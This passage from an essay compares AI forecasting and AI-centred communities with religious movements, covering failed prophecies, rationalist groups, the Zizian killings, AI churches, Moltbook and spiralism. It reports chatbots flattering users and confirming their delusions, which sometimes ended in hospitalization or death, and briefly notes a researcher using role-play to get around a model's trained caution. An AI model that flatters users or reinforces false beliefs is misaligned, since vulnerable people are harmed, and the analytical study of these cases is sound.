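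None of this shows how often groups survive a failed prophecy. Lorne Dawson, a sociologist of religion, reviewed later studies and found that many do. Dawson (1999) thought a faithful core of Martin's followers had carried on, which Kelly disputes. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) argues that scholars overestimate survival because groups that broke up are harder to find, and that groups in the published cases most often ended. He says that in two of Melton's five cases the group broke up immediately, and in a third it lost many of its members. Melton's evidence therefore shows how surviving groups explain a failure, but not that most groups survive one.

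Kelly also argues that groups do better when they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they base it on one person's revelations. AI forecasts usually rest on public data on computing power and test scores, so by analogy the belief should survive a missed date. But a sound scientific argument would survive too, so persistence alone wouldn't show that the belief is religious.

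AI forecasts also differ from religious prophecies in their purpose. George Chryssides, who studies the Jehovah's Witnesses, argues in *How Prophecy Succeeds* (2010) that neither the Witnesses nor biblical scholars think of prophecy as simply a prediction that can fail. The Witnesses' leaders have recalculated the last days several times. A religious group can say that a prophecy still has meaning after its date has passed, but an AI forecast's only purpose is to be accurate.

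### Near enough to worry about

In a 2016 essay for *Aeon*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi accused believers in the singularity of preferring dates close enough to worry about but too distant for the believers to live to see themselves proved wrong. Bostrom had made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called two decades a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change and noted that a typical forecaster has about that long left in his career. He concluded that such dates deserve suspicion, but not that the predicted machines would never arrive.

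Evidence supports part of this charge. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, made over several decades, and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions were much like non-experts'. But they found no sign that people choose dates to suit their own life expectancy. This counts against both Floridi's suggestion that forecasters choose dates they won't live to see and the opposite joke that they always expect utopia just before they die.

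Vinge fits Floridi's description in one sense. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came after 2030, and he died in 2024. But he could reasonably have hoped to see 2030, when he would have been 85. He also told readers that if the singularity failed to arrive, computer hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate its design. In 2007 he gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does Not Happen?"

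Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since 1999. The date was comfortably distant then, but it is now less than three years away, and he will be 81. Because he has kept the same date, his prediction is easy to test. He has been more lenient in scoring his earlier predictions. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and gave himself 86 per cent, counting some that he expected to come true within a couple of years. When Armstrong asked volunteers to assess the 2009 predictions, they judged fewer than half of them true or even weakly true. Kurzweil was stretching his deadlines, as Chase did, though by less, and his predictions were much better.

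Elon Musk, by contrast, said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans within five years, in 2024 that it would outdo any single person by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 that this might take until 2027. He never defined "smarter" precisely enough for anyone to tell when a prediction had failed.

Floridi's charge fits *AI 2027* badly. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. It describes, almost month by month, how AI could automate programming in early 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. Its writers can expect to still be working in the field when people find out whether the scenario was right.

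They have already revised their forecasts in both directions. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 by the time the scenario came out. In December 2025 the group published a new model that put full automation of programming about three years later than its previous model, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before then. In February 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. In April they moved their dates more than a year earlier, partly because AI agents had improved faster than expected.

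The dates have moved earlier as well as later, which weakens a sceptic's case for seeing the December revision as one more postponed apocalypse. Good forecasts shift in directions that nobody could have predicted, because a forecaster who keeps having to postpone an event should notice the pattern and choose a later date to begin with. Two revisions are too few to establish a pattern, and the group graded its own predictions. But it reported that events had run slower than it predicted, whereas Chase insisted he had been right all along.

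### After a missed date

Setting a new date is not in itself a sign of faith. Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived falls below half in the seventh year, so she expects it in about seven years. If a year passes without it and she has no reason to change her estimate, she will still expect it in about seven years. Her predicted date will have moved back a year, which an outsider could mistake for postponing a failed prophecy.

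In practice she should be unsure that the yearly chance is 10 per cent. She might start out thinking 20 per cent and 5 per cent equally likely. Five years without superintelligence would happen about 33 per cent of the time if the chance were 20 per cent a year, and 77 per cent of the time if it were 5. After five such years, her confidence in the higher figure should therefore fall from 50 per cent to about 30, and her predicted date should move back by more than five years, unless other evidence of progress makes up for it. A believer's confidence in the higher figure would not fall.

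A forecaster can also make her predictions easier to check. Before the date, she can describe the event precisely enough that even a hostile stranger could tell whether it had happened, and say what would change her mind. If she is wrong, she can admit it, explain which assumption failed, and let someone else grade the forecast. Melton and Balch describe the behaviour to worry about, in which a believer decides that the event happened in a less visible form, counts a smaller event as fulfilment, or says that the warning was a test.

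In July 2026 Altman said that the singularity had already begun, by which he meant a gradual change rather than the break Vinge had described. This is close to spiritualization, but Altman wasn't excusing a missed date of his own, and he may only have been promoting his company. If Kurzweil used the same definition in 2046 to claim success, he would be reinterpreting a failed prediction, as Edson did in 1844.

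Some important forecast dates have yet to pass, including the end of 2027 in *AI 2027*, Kurzweil's 2029 and Vinge's 2030. Until they do, nobody can compare these forecasters' behavior with that of the Millerites.

The history of failed prophecies also can't show how often warnings are wrong, because scholars chose to study groups whose prophecies had failed. The literature leaves out people who warned of a disaster that then happened, such as the engineers who said before 2005 that New Orleans's levees might not hold.

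Studies of movements also provide little evidence about people who don't belong to one. Even in Festinger and his colleagues' account, most followers who spent 21 December away from the group gave up their belief, because they had nobody to help them explain the failure. A programmer who is convinced by Good's argument but never meets anyone else who is has no group to reassure her and may have made no sacrifice to justify. If she is wrong about AI, the mistake is in the argument or in her reading of it.

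## Observation of rationalist, transhumanist and AI safety communities

Many people who expect superintelligence belong to a group, and a few researchers have observed such groups firsthand. Their work can test the function claim, which is that AI beliefs do for their holders what a religion does.

### What the field studies saw

For *Machines for Making Gods* (2022), the anthropologist Jon Bialecki spent several years following the Mormon Transhumanist Association, a small group with roots in Utah whose members themselves see the resemblance between transhumanism and religion. He attended its conferences and meetings, interviewed members and read their online discussions. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints teaches that people can become like God, and its members undergo baptism on behalf of the dead. Mormon transhumanists think God may intend people to use technology to become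 gods and to raise the dead. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein asked Lincoln Cannon, one of the association's founders, about the resurrection and the singularity, and Cannon answered, "In my mind they're the same thing."

Cannon's answer is about as strong as evidence of resemblance gets. But Bialecki's subjects are a poor test of the function claim, because most of them already had a church that gave them hymns, rules and a community, so transhumanism didn't have to provide these. They are also hard to reconcile with the view that belief in the singularity replaces lost faith, since they had kept theirs.

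Beth Singler's fieldwork covered mostly secular people. Her 2019 article "Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism" draws on online and in-person observation of transhumanists and groups that discuss superintelligence. She found hope and dread about the same predicted events, which supports part of the function claim, because it shows that the forecasts matter to these people emotionally as well as intellectually. It doesn't show that the feelings are religious, since a person who believes a nuclear war is likely would also feel dread. In her interview with Brickell, Singler adds that people who discuss AI often avoid religion partly because they fear "doing the 'things' of religion", such as praying or keeping icons. If she is right, these communities should have many ideas about the end of history but little ritual.

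Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the AI safety field in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), which appeared in the same issue of *First Monday* as the TESCREAL paper. They examined four kinds of activity, which they call "sites", and argue that these reinforce one another. The sites are career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read about extinction on a forum, get advice from an organisation that ranks AI safety among the best careers, and win a prize from a funder with the same worries. Her friendships, income and reputation would then all depend on people who share her view of the danger, which could make it hard for her to change her mind.

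This is a serious worry about the quality of the field's research, but it isn't specific to religion. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina popularised the term "epistemic culture" in a study of particle physicists and molecular biologists, who also train each other, fund each other and decide together what counts as a result. Ahmed and her colleagues would need to show that AI safety researchers are more insulated from criticism than other scientists. That may be true, since much of the field's early work appeared on its own forums rather than in journals with outside reviewers.

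### Epstein's checklist

Greg Epstein makes the broadest case in *Tech Agnostic* (2024), arguing that technology has acquired a religion's doctrine, ritual, moral codes and congregations. He covers all of tech culture, including everyone who checks their phone when they wake up, so much of his evidence concerns people with no opinion about superintelligence. He thinks tech culture keeps reusing religious patterns because people evolved them to cope with anxiety about death and the future.

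Epstein cites Roko's basilisk, an imagined machine that punishes those who failed to help build it, as an example of doctrine. He describes the belief community around it as larger and more influential than Way of the Future, an AI church. But nobody meets to honour the basilisk, and Epstein concedes that many who discuss such ideas may be joking.

The belief that superintelligence may arrive soon and could kill everyone is a better candidate for doctrine. Many rationalists hold it, but they disagree bitterly about what to do. Ozy Brennan told Religion News Service of regularly going to parties where about half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct, because some of them work for AI companies. Epstein compares such quarrels to skirmishes between sects or denominations. That may be fair, but if agreement and disagreement both count as evidence of religion, observing these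 communities can't provide evidence against his view.

The communities' rituals most clearly fit what Epstein would expect, and not what Singler's remark suggests. In 2011 Raymond Arnold, a rationalist then living in New York, held a winter solstice celebration designed for people without a religion, and rationalists in several cities now hold one every year. The audience sings and listens to speeches while the organisers gradually put out the lights. At the darkest point somebody usually talks about death or the dangers facing humanity, and then the lights come back. This is the kind of shared rite Durkheim had in mind, although the songs mostly celebrate human effort and discovery, and participants do not pray to a superintelligence.

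The best-known moral rule comes from effective altruism. Giving What We Can, which the philosopher Toby Ord launched in Oxford in 2009, asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The biblical tithe is also a tenth. But a Latter-day Saint who doesn't pay a full tithe can't enter the temple, while someone who abandons the pledge may lose only the good opinion of some friends. Much of the money goes to global health, so the pledge is weak evidence about belief in AI.

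Group houses, where rationalists live together to save rent and be near friends, serve as congregations. Mike Blume lived in the first, Benton House, which was meant to recruit talented young people. He arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed. Brennan reports in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) that Blume got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives to AI safety and global health charities. The belief gave him a purpose and the house gave him company, so his story is good evidence for the function claim.

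A residential university or a political party would pass the same test. New students attend ceremonies in gowns that descend from medieval clerical dress, live together, accept an honour code, and get letters asking for donations for the rest of their lives. A party has a platform, conventions, dues, and volunteers who canvass because they think the country's future depends on it. Epstein's four items can't identify a religion unless universities and parties are religions too.

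A more useful question is how much of its members' lives a group takes over and what they lose by leaving. The sociologist Lewis Coser called organisations that demand total commitment "greedy institutions", and his examples included Jesuits and Bolsheviks. By this measure the rationalist community as a whole is rather undemanding, though some small groups around it have been demanding.

### How small groups turned coercive

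Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with such groups, and some who knew the movement in its early days. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, several of them harmless. The harmful ones included Leverage Research, an organisation that studied psychology, and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose members used a role-playing game as a guide to life.

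Leverage tried to build a complete theory of the mind. Its researchers used a technique called belief reporting, in which a person resolved to tell the truth and then said what he "really" believed. A passing irritation with his girlfriend could become a "discovery" that he didn't love her. Sessions could last six hours or more. Some researchers concluded that mental processes pass from person to person through tiny facial expressions, and they called these processes demons. Most technologists who talk about demons are speaking metaphorically, but a number of people at Leverage gradually came to take the idea literally. Rival factions eventually fought each other with occult rituals.

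Part of Brennan's explanation is that Yudkowsky's early essays, known as the Sequences, seem to promise that anyone who learns to think properly can solve their problems and help to save the world. This attracts people in serious difficulty, including some with mental illness or nowhere affordable to live, who then find it hard to leave. Brennan doesn't think vulnerability is a full explanation, because Blume was vulnerable too and Benton House did him good.

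Isolation made things worse. Leverage's researchers lived together and mostly dated each other, and the organisation provided meals, transport and help in a crisis. It also encouraged its research teams to keep secrets from one another, so the sensible teams couldn't correct the others. At Black Lotus, if a member complained about the leader, the leader would consult several followers and send the one who agreed with him to talk to her.

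Most of Brennan's interviewees also blamed the beliefs themselves. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on whatever an argument implies, even if the action is odd. That helped some of them respond early to Covid-19, but it is risky when the argument is wrong. A person who believes everyone may die soon, but can't contribute to AI safety because of depression or poor concentration, may do almost anything to fix herself, including sitting through ten hours of amateur therapy. Several interviewees worried about consequentialism, the view that only results matter, because a large enough benefit can appear to justify any harm.

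Brennan thinks the most telling difference between the groups was what they did all day. Those that functioned well had a task in the outside world, such as learning to program or launching a cryptocurrency, while those that went wrong talked endlessly about psychology and each other. Causation may partly run the other way, since people who are coping well are more likely to choose a practical project. Still, residents of Benton House and the worst-off researchers at Leverage belonged to the same movement and had similar fears about AI, so the difference in how they fared must come largely from something else.

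### The Zizians

The most violent group was nicknamed after its alleged leader, Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had been part of the rationalist community in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members were vegan anarchists and transhumanists, many of them transgender. They had turned against the mainstream rationalist organisations well before anyone died. In 2019, police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest outside a rationalist retreat in California.

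Six deaths are linked to the group. In November 2022, according to prosecutors, several members attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, in Vallejo, California, and Lind shot and killed one of them, Emma Borhanian. Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of group member Michelle Zajko, died of gunshot wounds in Pennsylvania on 31 December that year. Lind survived the November attack but was stabbed to death in January 2025, before he could testify. Three days later, David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a member of the group, died in a shoot-out during a traffic stop in Vermont. Read's *the zizians and the rationalist death* calls the group a cult implicated in at least six murders. That overstates the record, because Bauckholt died in an exchange of fire with federal agents and Lind shot Borhanian in what the authorities treated as self-defence. They did, however, charge two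 of the other alleged attackers with murder over Borhanian's death.

The courts have settled little. Prosecutors have charged Maximilian Snyder with Lind's murder and Teresa Youngblut over Maland's death. The Blaze's *'Did not act alone'* (2026) reports that Michelle Zajko was charged on 24 June 2026 with murdering her parents, and that the district attorney said she had accomplices he could not yet name. Haber Aktüel's *Zizians Üyesine Anne Babasını Öldürme Suçlaması* reports that Zajko denies the murders and has suggested that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. It also reports that LaSota rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that her friends became a cult.

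No prosecutor has charged LaSota with a killing. Moise (2026) reports in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* that she has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing guns and ammunition as a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison. At a hearing on 12 November 2026, she insisted on dismissing her lawyer, although the judge warned her that it would be a big mistake. Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she will now represent herself.

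Brennan attributes the violence to an obscure version of decision theory under which the Zizians should always escalate when threatened. The theory starts from the sensible point that people have less reason to threaten you if they can predict that you will fight back whatever the consequences. But this works only on people who make that prediction. A Border Patrol agent at a traffic stop knows nothing about the driver's decision theory, so escalating gets people killed without deterring anyone. Brennan thinks belief mattered more than a leader's control, because Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. Brennan also calls this account speculative, since the group has no former members to interview and none of the defendants' motives has been established at trial.

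Fear of AI played a less direct part. One of Brennan's interviewees thought the prospect of extinction made every action feel so momentous that an argument about the dishes and a gunfight with the police seemed about equally serious. This is plausible, but the rule about threats doesn't follow from any forecast about AI.

The killings also don't show how dangerous rationalists are in general. If ten thousand people have belonged to the community over the past decade, which is a guess because nobody keeps a list, the American homicide rate of five or six a year per 100,000 people would predict five or six killings by them in that time. Prosecutors have charged people linked to the Zizians over five deaths, or four excluding Borhanian, whom Lind shot. Rationalists tend to be well educated and many have good jobs, and murder is rarer among such people, so four could still be unusually high.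 But all four are tied to one small circle, which makes them more like one observation than four. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". To find out, somebody would also have to count the group houses where nothing serious went wrong.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:45 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It bounced off, and nobody was hurt. Less than two hours later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly struck the doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill the people inside.

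Moreno-Gama was carrying a document in three parts, according to Metro Weekly's *Sam Altman’s Home Firebombed, Then Shot At Days Later* (2026). The first part threatened AI executives and investors, and the second warned that AI would wipe out humanity. The third told Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* quotes another line, in which the writer says he "must lead by example" if he is going to urge others to kill. In an earlier online essay, "A Eulogy for Man", Moreno-Gama had praised the warrior and the martyr, who are willing to kill or die for an idea. The references to a divine sign and martyrdom sound religious in a way that Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not.

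Illness may explain much of this. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama's parents said he had recently been through a mental health crisis, and that his lawyer said in July that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers were not then pursuing that option. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. Psychosis and ideology could both have contributed, because people who lose touch with reality often build their delusions from ideas they already had.

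Moreno-Gama had said on a podcast in January that he was an "AI safetyist" influenced by Yudkowsky. After the attack, Yudkowsky condemned violence, wrote that "only law can prevent extinction", and partly blamed accelerationists. Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist, wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence, and attached a photograph of Charles Manson.

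The comparison with Manson doesn't fit the facts known so far. Manson lived with his followers and sent them out to kill. Moreno-Gama used the Discord chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI. When he wrote there in December that it was "time to actually act", a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned (The Decoder, *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home*, 2026). Police later looked for a young woman who had phoned his hotel and might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026), but even if she did, that wouldn't make PauseAI responsible.

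Andreessen's underlying worry has some basis. People who believe that a few executives are about to kill everyone can talk themselves into violence, and saying "only law" may not stop all of them, especially when Yudkowsky and Soares would have governments destroy a data centre as a last resort. Brennan had already recommended in 2025 that rationalists teach "ethical injunctions", rules against acts such as murder that a person should follow however good the argument for breaking them seems. But any belief with very high stakes carries this danger. Some opponents of abortion have murdered doctors, and most of the movement condemned the murders. The murders gave the movement a reason to watch its language and its members, but they had no bearing on whether abortion is wrong.

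### Insiders and former members

Brennan's interviewees included exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. Some would probably have refused to talk to a stranger. But someone who has spent years at parties where guests discuss the end of the world may no longer notice what would alarm a visitor, and may be slow to think the worst of friends. Brennan's conclusion that the wider community is "remarkably functional" could well be true, but one would expect it from someone who stayed in the community.

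Émile Torres wrote alongside leading transhumanists in the early 2010s and now identifies as an "ardent apostate". Former members can describe pressures that current members take for granted, but they may also be tempted to retell their earlier life as an escape. Torres's inside knowledge also predates ChatGPT, which brought thousands of newcomers into AI safety.

Scholars of new religious movements have argued for decades about how far to trust such testimony. The sociologist Bryan Wilson distrusted former members' accounts because he thought they had too much reason to justify leaving. Benjamin Zablocki compared the accounts of members and former members of religious communities and found them about equally reliable. Both groups are unusual in caring enough to give an account. People who came to a few meetups, read some of the Sequences and drifted away rarely write about it, and they may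 well outnumber everyone else.

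## Churches and spiritual movements built around AI

Most people in the rationalist and AI safety communities would deny belonging to a religion, but a few small groups built around AI claim to be one, or at least call themselves a church. Way of the Future, Theta Noir and the Church of Molt are not well described as new movements that worship AI as a god, though a Swedish magazine article, Fokus' *Anden i maskinen* (2026), presents them that way.

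### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who helped develop Google's self-driving cars, founded Way of the Future in California in 2015 as a non-profit religious corporation. The public learned of it in 2017. Its stated purpose was to develop and promote the realisation of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". It was tax-exempt, and Levandowski was its leader and unpaid chief executive.

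Levandowski expected machines to become far more intelligent than people and then take charge. He wanted a peaceful transfer of power and hoped the machines would look after people who had treated them with respect. The church's website proposed recording who had helped with the transition, and for how long, so that the machines could see who was friendly. This resembles Roko's basilisk, except that the machines would favour those who helped rather than torture those who didn't. Levandowski told *Wired* that he did not mean a god who causes lightning or hurricanes, but asked what else anyone would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human.

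Levandowski planned a scripture and public worship for his church, but there is little sign that anybody ever worshipped. An Uber executive said he had not known that he had a role in it. By the time the church's closure became public in 2021, Levandowski had given its funds, about $170,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation. The sum had not changed since 2017, which suggests that no congregation was making donations or renting a hall. Levandowski took no salary and gave all the money away, which also counts against the suspicion that the church was a tax dodge.

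Anthony Levandowski's church, Way of the Future, was preparing for a god that nobody had built, at least in its first form. He reopened it in 2023 and claimed that "a couple thousand people" wanted a spiritual connection with AI through it. That figure is his own estimate of how many people are interested, not how many attend.

### Turing Church and Theta Noir

Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist who had worked for the European Space Agency, started the Turing Church, a mainly online group, around 2010. The name is a pun on the Church–Turing thesis, a principle about what computers can calculate, named after the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. In *Tales of the Turing Church* (2018), Prisco hopes that our descendants, or beings already far ahead of us, will have science advanced enough to copy the dead from the past and bring them back to life. He sees AI as one means to this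 and doesn't ask anyone to worship today's systems.

Prisco is useful evidence for the descent claim because he names his sources, including Fedorov and Tipler. He has also belonged to the Mormon Transhumanist Association. Prisco's own group has no fixed creed, and its online followers are hard to count because people can read its mailing list without committing to anything. Terasem, another movement from transhumanist circles, hopes to revive people from their stored data.

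Theta Noir began in 2020 as a group of artists making an album. They added symbols, videos, poems and live rituals devoted to MENA, an imaginary future AI. In 2023 they released an interactive story that worked as a game, with an operating manual full of coded messages for players to decipher. Reference works call Theta Noir a new religious movement, but the group describes itself on its website as a performance art project that creates "speculative counter-myths" about AI. Somebody could still have a sincere religious experience at one of its rituals, as people do at concerts. Without interviews with participants, though, there is no reason to reject the artists' description.

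### The Church of Molt

Moltbook, an internet forum that officially allowed only AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks) to post, opened on 28 January 2026. The next day, an agent announced there that the Church of Molt was open and that 63 seats for prophets were still available.

The church's religion, Crustafarianism, is based on a real limit on how much text a language model can consider at once. An agent loses whatever no longer fits unless it has saved a copy, and the scriptures treat this loss as a kind of death. The remedy is "molting", named after the way lobsters shed their shells, in which the agent discards stale information, keeps what is true and carries on. New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* lists five tenets, three rituals and 32 verses, and names an agent called RenBot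 as the founder. Fortune (2026) calls the guiding text "The Book of Molt". Much of it is sound advice for software, such as "Praise the bug report", and New Humanist finds plenty of good practice in it but no real moral code.

The church claims 1,061 adherents on its website. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of 27,269 agents on Moltbook, found that the religion's forum had 153 posts and 51 subscribers. Neither the adherent count nor the subscriber count shows how many people are believers, because one person could register any number of agents. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but security researchers found that they belonged to about 17,000 human accounts.

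It is unclear how much people directed the church. *Agents in the Wild* describes religion on Moltbook as emerging "organically". ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reproduces a post in which an agent's owner claims to have given the agent access to the forum, gone to sleep and woken up to find a religion with 43 prophets, a theology and a website. The owner had an obvious interest in telling this story.

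In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. The software wakes each agent at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, but its owner can tell it to post at any time. For every agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Li treated a result below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. The account that founded the church, Crustafarianism, scored above 1. A security breach closed the site for 44 hours, and owners had to log their agents in again. Afterwards, the share of content about Crustafarianism fell from 0.51 to 0.18 per cent, which suggests that it had depended on people's efforts.

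This evidence is weaker than Li suggests. Li stresses that none of six viral topics, including the religion, came from a clearly autonomous agent. But only 15 per cent of the agents counted as autonomous, and Li could classify the first poster for only four of the topics. If those four posters had been picked at random, there would be about an even chance that none was autonomous. Li also contradicts himself about which agents came back first after the shutdown, which matters because the shutdown was the main check on his method. He thinks a human wrote the founding post because its tone is absurd, but language models easily produce that tone.

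The most likely account is that a language model wrote most of the scripture after at least one person started it. Even if nobody prompted the agent that night, it would have relied on a personality file its owner could edit and a model trained on human scriptures. Outsiders can't tell how much of the idea was the agent's without seeing the owner's instructions.

Moltbook also had little of the moral community that Durkheim thought a religion needs. When one agent commented on another's posts, the other reciprocated about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 per cent on human social networks.

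### Believers without a church

Some people come to believe, without any founder's prompting, that the chatbot they already use is awake or divine. In 2025, journalists began reporting on online groups whose members share this belief and write constantly about spirals, recursion and awakening. These groups are now known by the name "spiralism". *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) describes their shared vocabulary, recognisable style of posting and frequent encouragement of one another.

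In April 2025 OpenAI admitted that an update had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. The same month, ChatGPT became able to draw on a user's earlier conversations. Some members of the spiral groups date their change of outlook to this period. Pollak and colleagues call it an unintentional natural experiment, but say nobody has yet measured whether the number of believers rose.

Adele Lopez, who described the pattern on LessWrong in 2025, noticed that users were posting prompts, written by their chatbots, meant to bring out the same personality in other people's chatbots. The belief can therefore spread without a preacher. It also means the groups have no leader to demand obedience and no way to punish people who leave, so "cult", which *Rolling Stone* used in quotation marks, fits them poorly. But researchers know about these groups largely from public posts, which overrepresent people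 who post a lot.

In Fokus, Daniel Alm, who wrote his master's thesis on AI and religion, suggests why a chatbot might attract this kind of devotion. He quotes Levandowski's promise that people would be able to talk to God and "know that it's listening", which he sees as a move from faith to immediate response. Many traditional believers would say that God answers them too. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann found that charismatic Christians learn to recognise God's voice over months of practice, and that at first they hear it as their own. Pollak and colleagues think a chatbot shortens this process because the user no longer has to imagine the other side of the conversation. It may also remove a safeguard, since a member of a congregation has a pastor and friends who might notice something going wrong. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements of how long either process takes.

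### Where the mystical language comes from

In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) tried to trace the spiritual language of chatbots to its sources. In March 2024, Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, held two conversations with Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus. The first, of 43,000 words, was mainly about consciousness. The second, of 14,000 words, was about the end of the world and spiritual liberation. He opened both with role-play that got around the model's trained caution, then kept urging it to go further. The paper treats the transcripts much as Singler would treat an interview with a member of a religious movement, leaving aside whether the claims in them are true.

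The model's images came from Hinduism, Buddhism, Christianity, Gnosticism, modern paganism and the New Age movement, but Islam was largely missing. It misquoted a Buddhist mantra and a ritual by the occultist Aleister Crowley. It also wrote about Teilhard's Omega Point and "mindfire", a word Shanahan had introduced and the paper traces to Moravec's vision of thought spreading across the universe. Jesuit theology and robotics appear together in the transcripts because people had already combined them in the model's training text. A historian can therefore use the transcripts to see which ideas often occur together, but not to learn who took them from whom.

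Shanahan also led the conversations. After he asked the model to become Maitreya, the future Buddha, it repeatedly used that name for itself, and it wrote in whispers only when he did. Shanahan and Singler acknowledge that an ethnographer would avoid leading a person this way. Their transcripts show what a model can produce for someone who wants a spiritual conversation, but not how often a model starts one.

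In May 2025, Anthropic published the system card for Claude 4, a technical report that described what happened when copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with very little instruction. The conversations usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then to cosmic unity, with Sanskrit phrases, strings of emoji or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state into which conversations tend to settle, and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The same drift occurred within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of tests in which the model had a particular role or task.

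The drift may happen because each copy politely builds on the other's last message, so a slight leaning towards warm, spiritual talk grows with every exchange. A person who welcomes everything a chatbot writes could set off the same process. But many accounts of spiralism concern ChatGPT, another company's model, so the drift in Claude is only indirect evidence about how those beliefs form. It also isn't evidence that Claude had a religious experience. Shanahan and Singler point out that the models of early 2024 did no computing between messages, so a model that wrote "I often think about human history" could not have been describing anything like a person's continuous thinking.

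Some people have made money from this material. Andy Ayrey created an agent called Terminal of Truths, trained on text from conversations between copies of Claude. In 2024 it began to promote a mock religion based on an old pornographic meme, and an anonymous user created a cryptocurrency to match. Within little more than a week the coins were worth over $500 million in total. Most buyers were presumably motivated by profit rather than religious belief. Shanahan and Singler cite the episode as an example of "hyperstition", a story that becomes real because people act on it. The coin became valuable because buyers expected other people to want it.

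Singler had considered the wider question in a 2023 essay, "Will AI Create a Religion?" The cases since then suggest that AI can easily supply a religion's texts, while people still choose which texts to post, which to believe and whom to meet. She and Shanahan expect movements centred on AI to keep growing. They compare these movements with Spiritualism, the nineteenth-century movement to contact the dead, which arose as the telegraph was making long-distance communication common. However, anyone with an internet connection can consult a chatbot, whereas Spiritualists needed a medium.

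### Religious experience and illness

Some people have become seriously ill while using chatbots. In an August 2026 paper, Pollak and colleagues describe cases in which a chatbot confirmed and elaborated a user's false beliefs, often about a conscious or all-knowing AI. These cases ended in hospitalization, suicide or homicide. Pollak and colleagues present no new data. They propose that these cases are the extreme end of something much more common, which they call philosophical vertigo.

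They mean a loosening of people's ordinary standards for deciding what is real. They give it three parts: shock at having to reconsider what kinds of beings exist, doubt about which authorities to trust, and a feeling that everything is urgent and full of meaning. It can come from conversations with a chatbot or simply from regularly seeing headlines about AI. It need not be an illness for most people, and some may find that it improves their lives.

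The idea of a continuum is the least certain part. The people who became ill might have done so anyway, with the chatbot supplying the subject of their delusions, much as radio and television did for earlier patients. Pollak and colleagues note that some had no recorded history of severe mental illness, but earlier illness may have gone unrecorded. To test the idea, researchers would need to follow ordinary users over time and see whether mild spiritual preoccupations turn into delusions more often than in similar people who don't use chatbots.

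What someone believes is a poor guide to whether they are ill. Diagnostic manuals define delusions partly by their resistance to contrary evidence, and one of them excludes beliefs that a person's culture accepts. Polls suggest that around a tenth of adults think some AI is already conscious, so it is no longer clear whether that exclusion covers the belief. Pollak and colleagues suggest giving more weight to how the belief affects someone's life. On that approach, a woman who meditates with a chatbot every morning, goes to work and sees her friends has an unusual spiritual practice. If she stops sleeping and cuts off her family because the chatbot has given her a mission, she needs help, even if she is right that it is conscious.

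Two of the paper's three contributors have received research funding from OpenAI, and Shanahan works for Google's parent company. They disclose both facts, and the paper is not flattering to either company.

### Are the worshippers also the forecasters?

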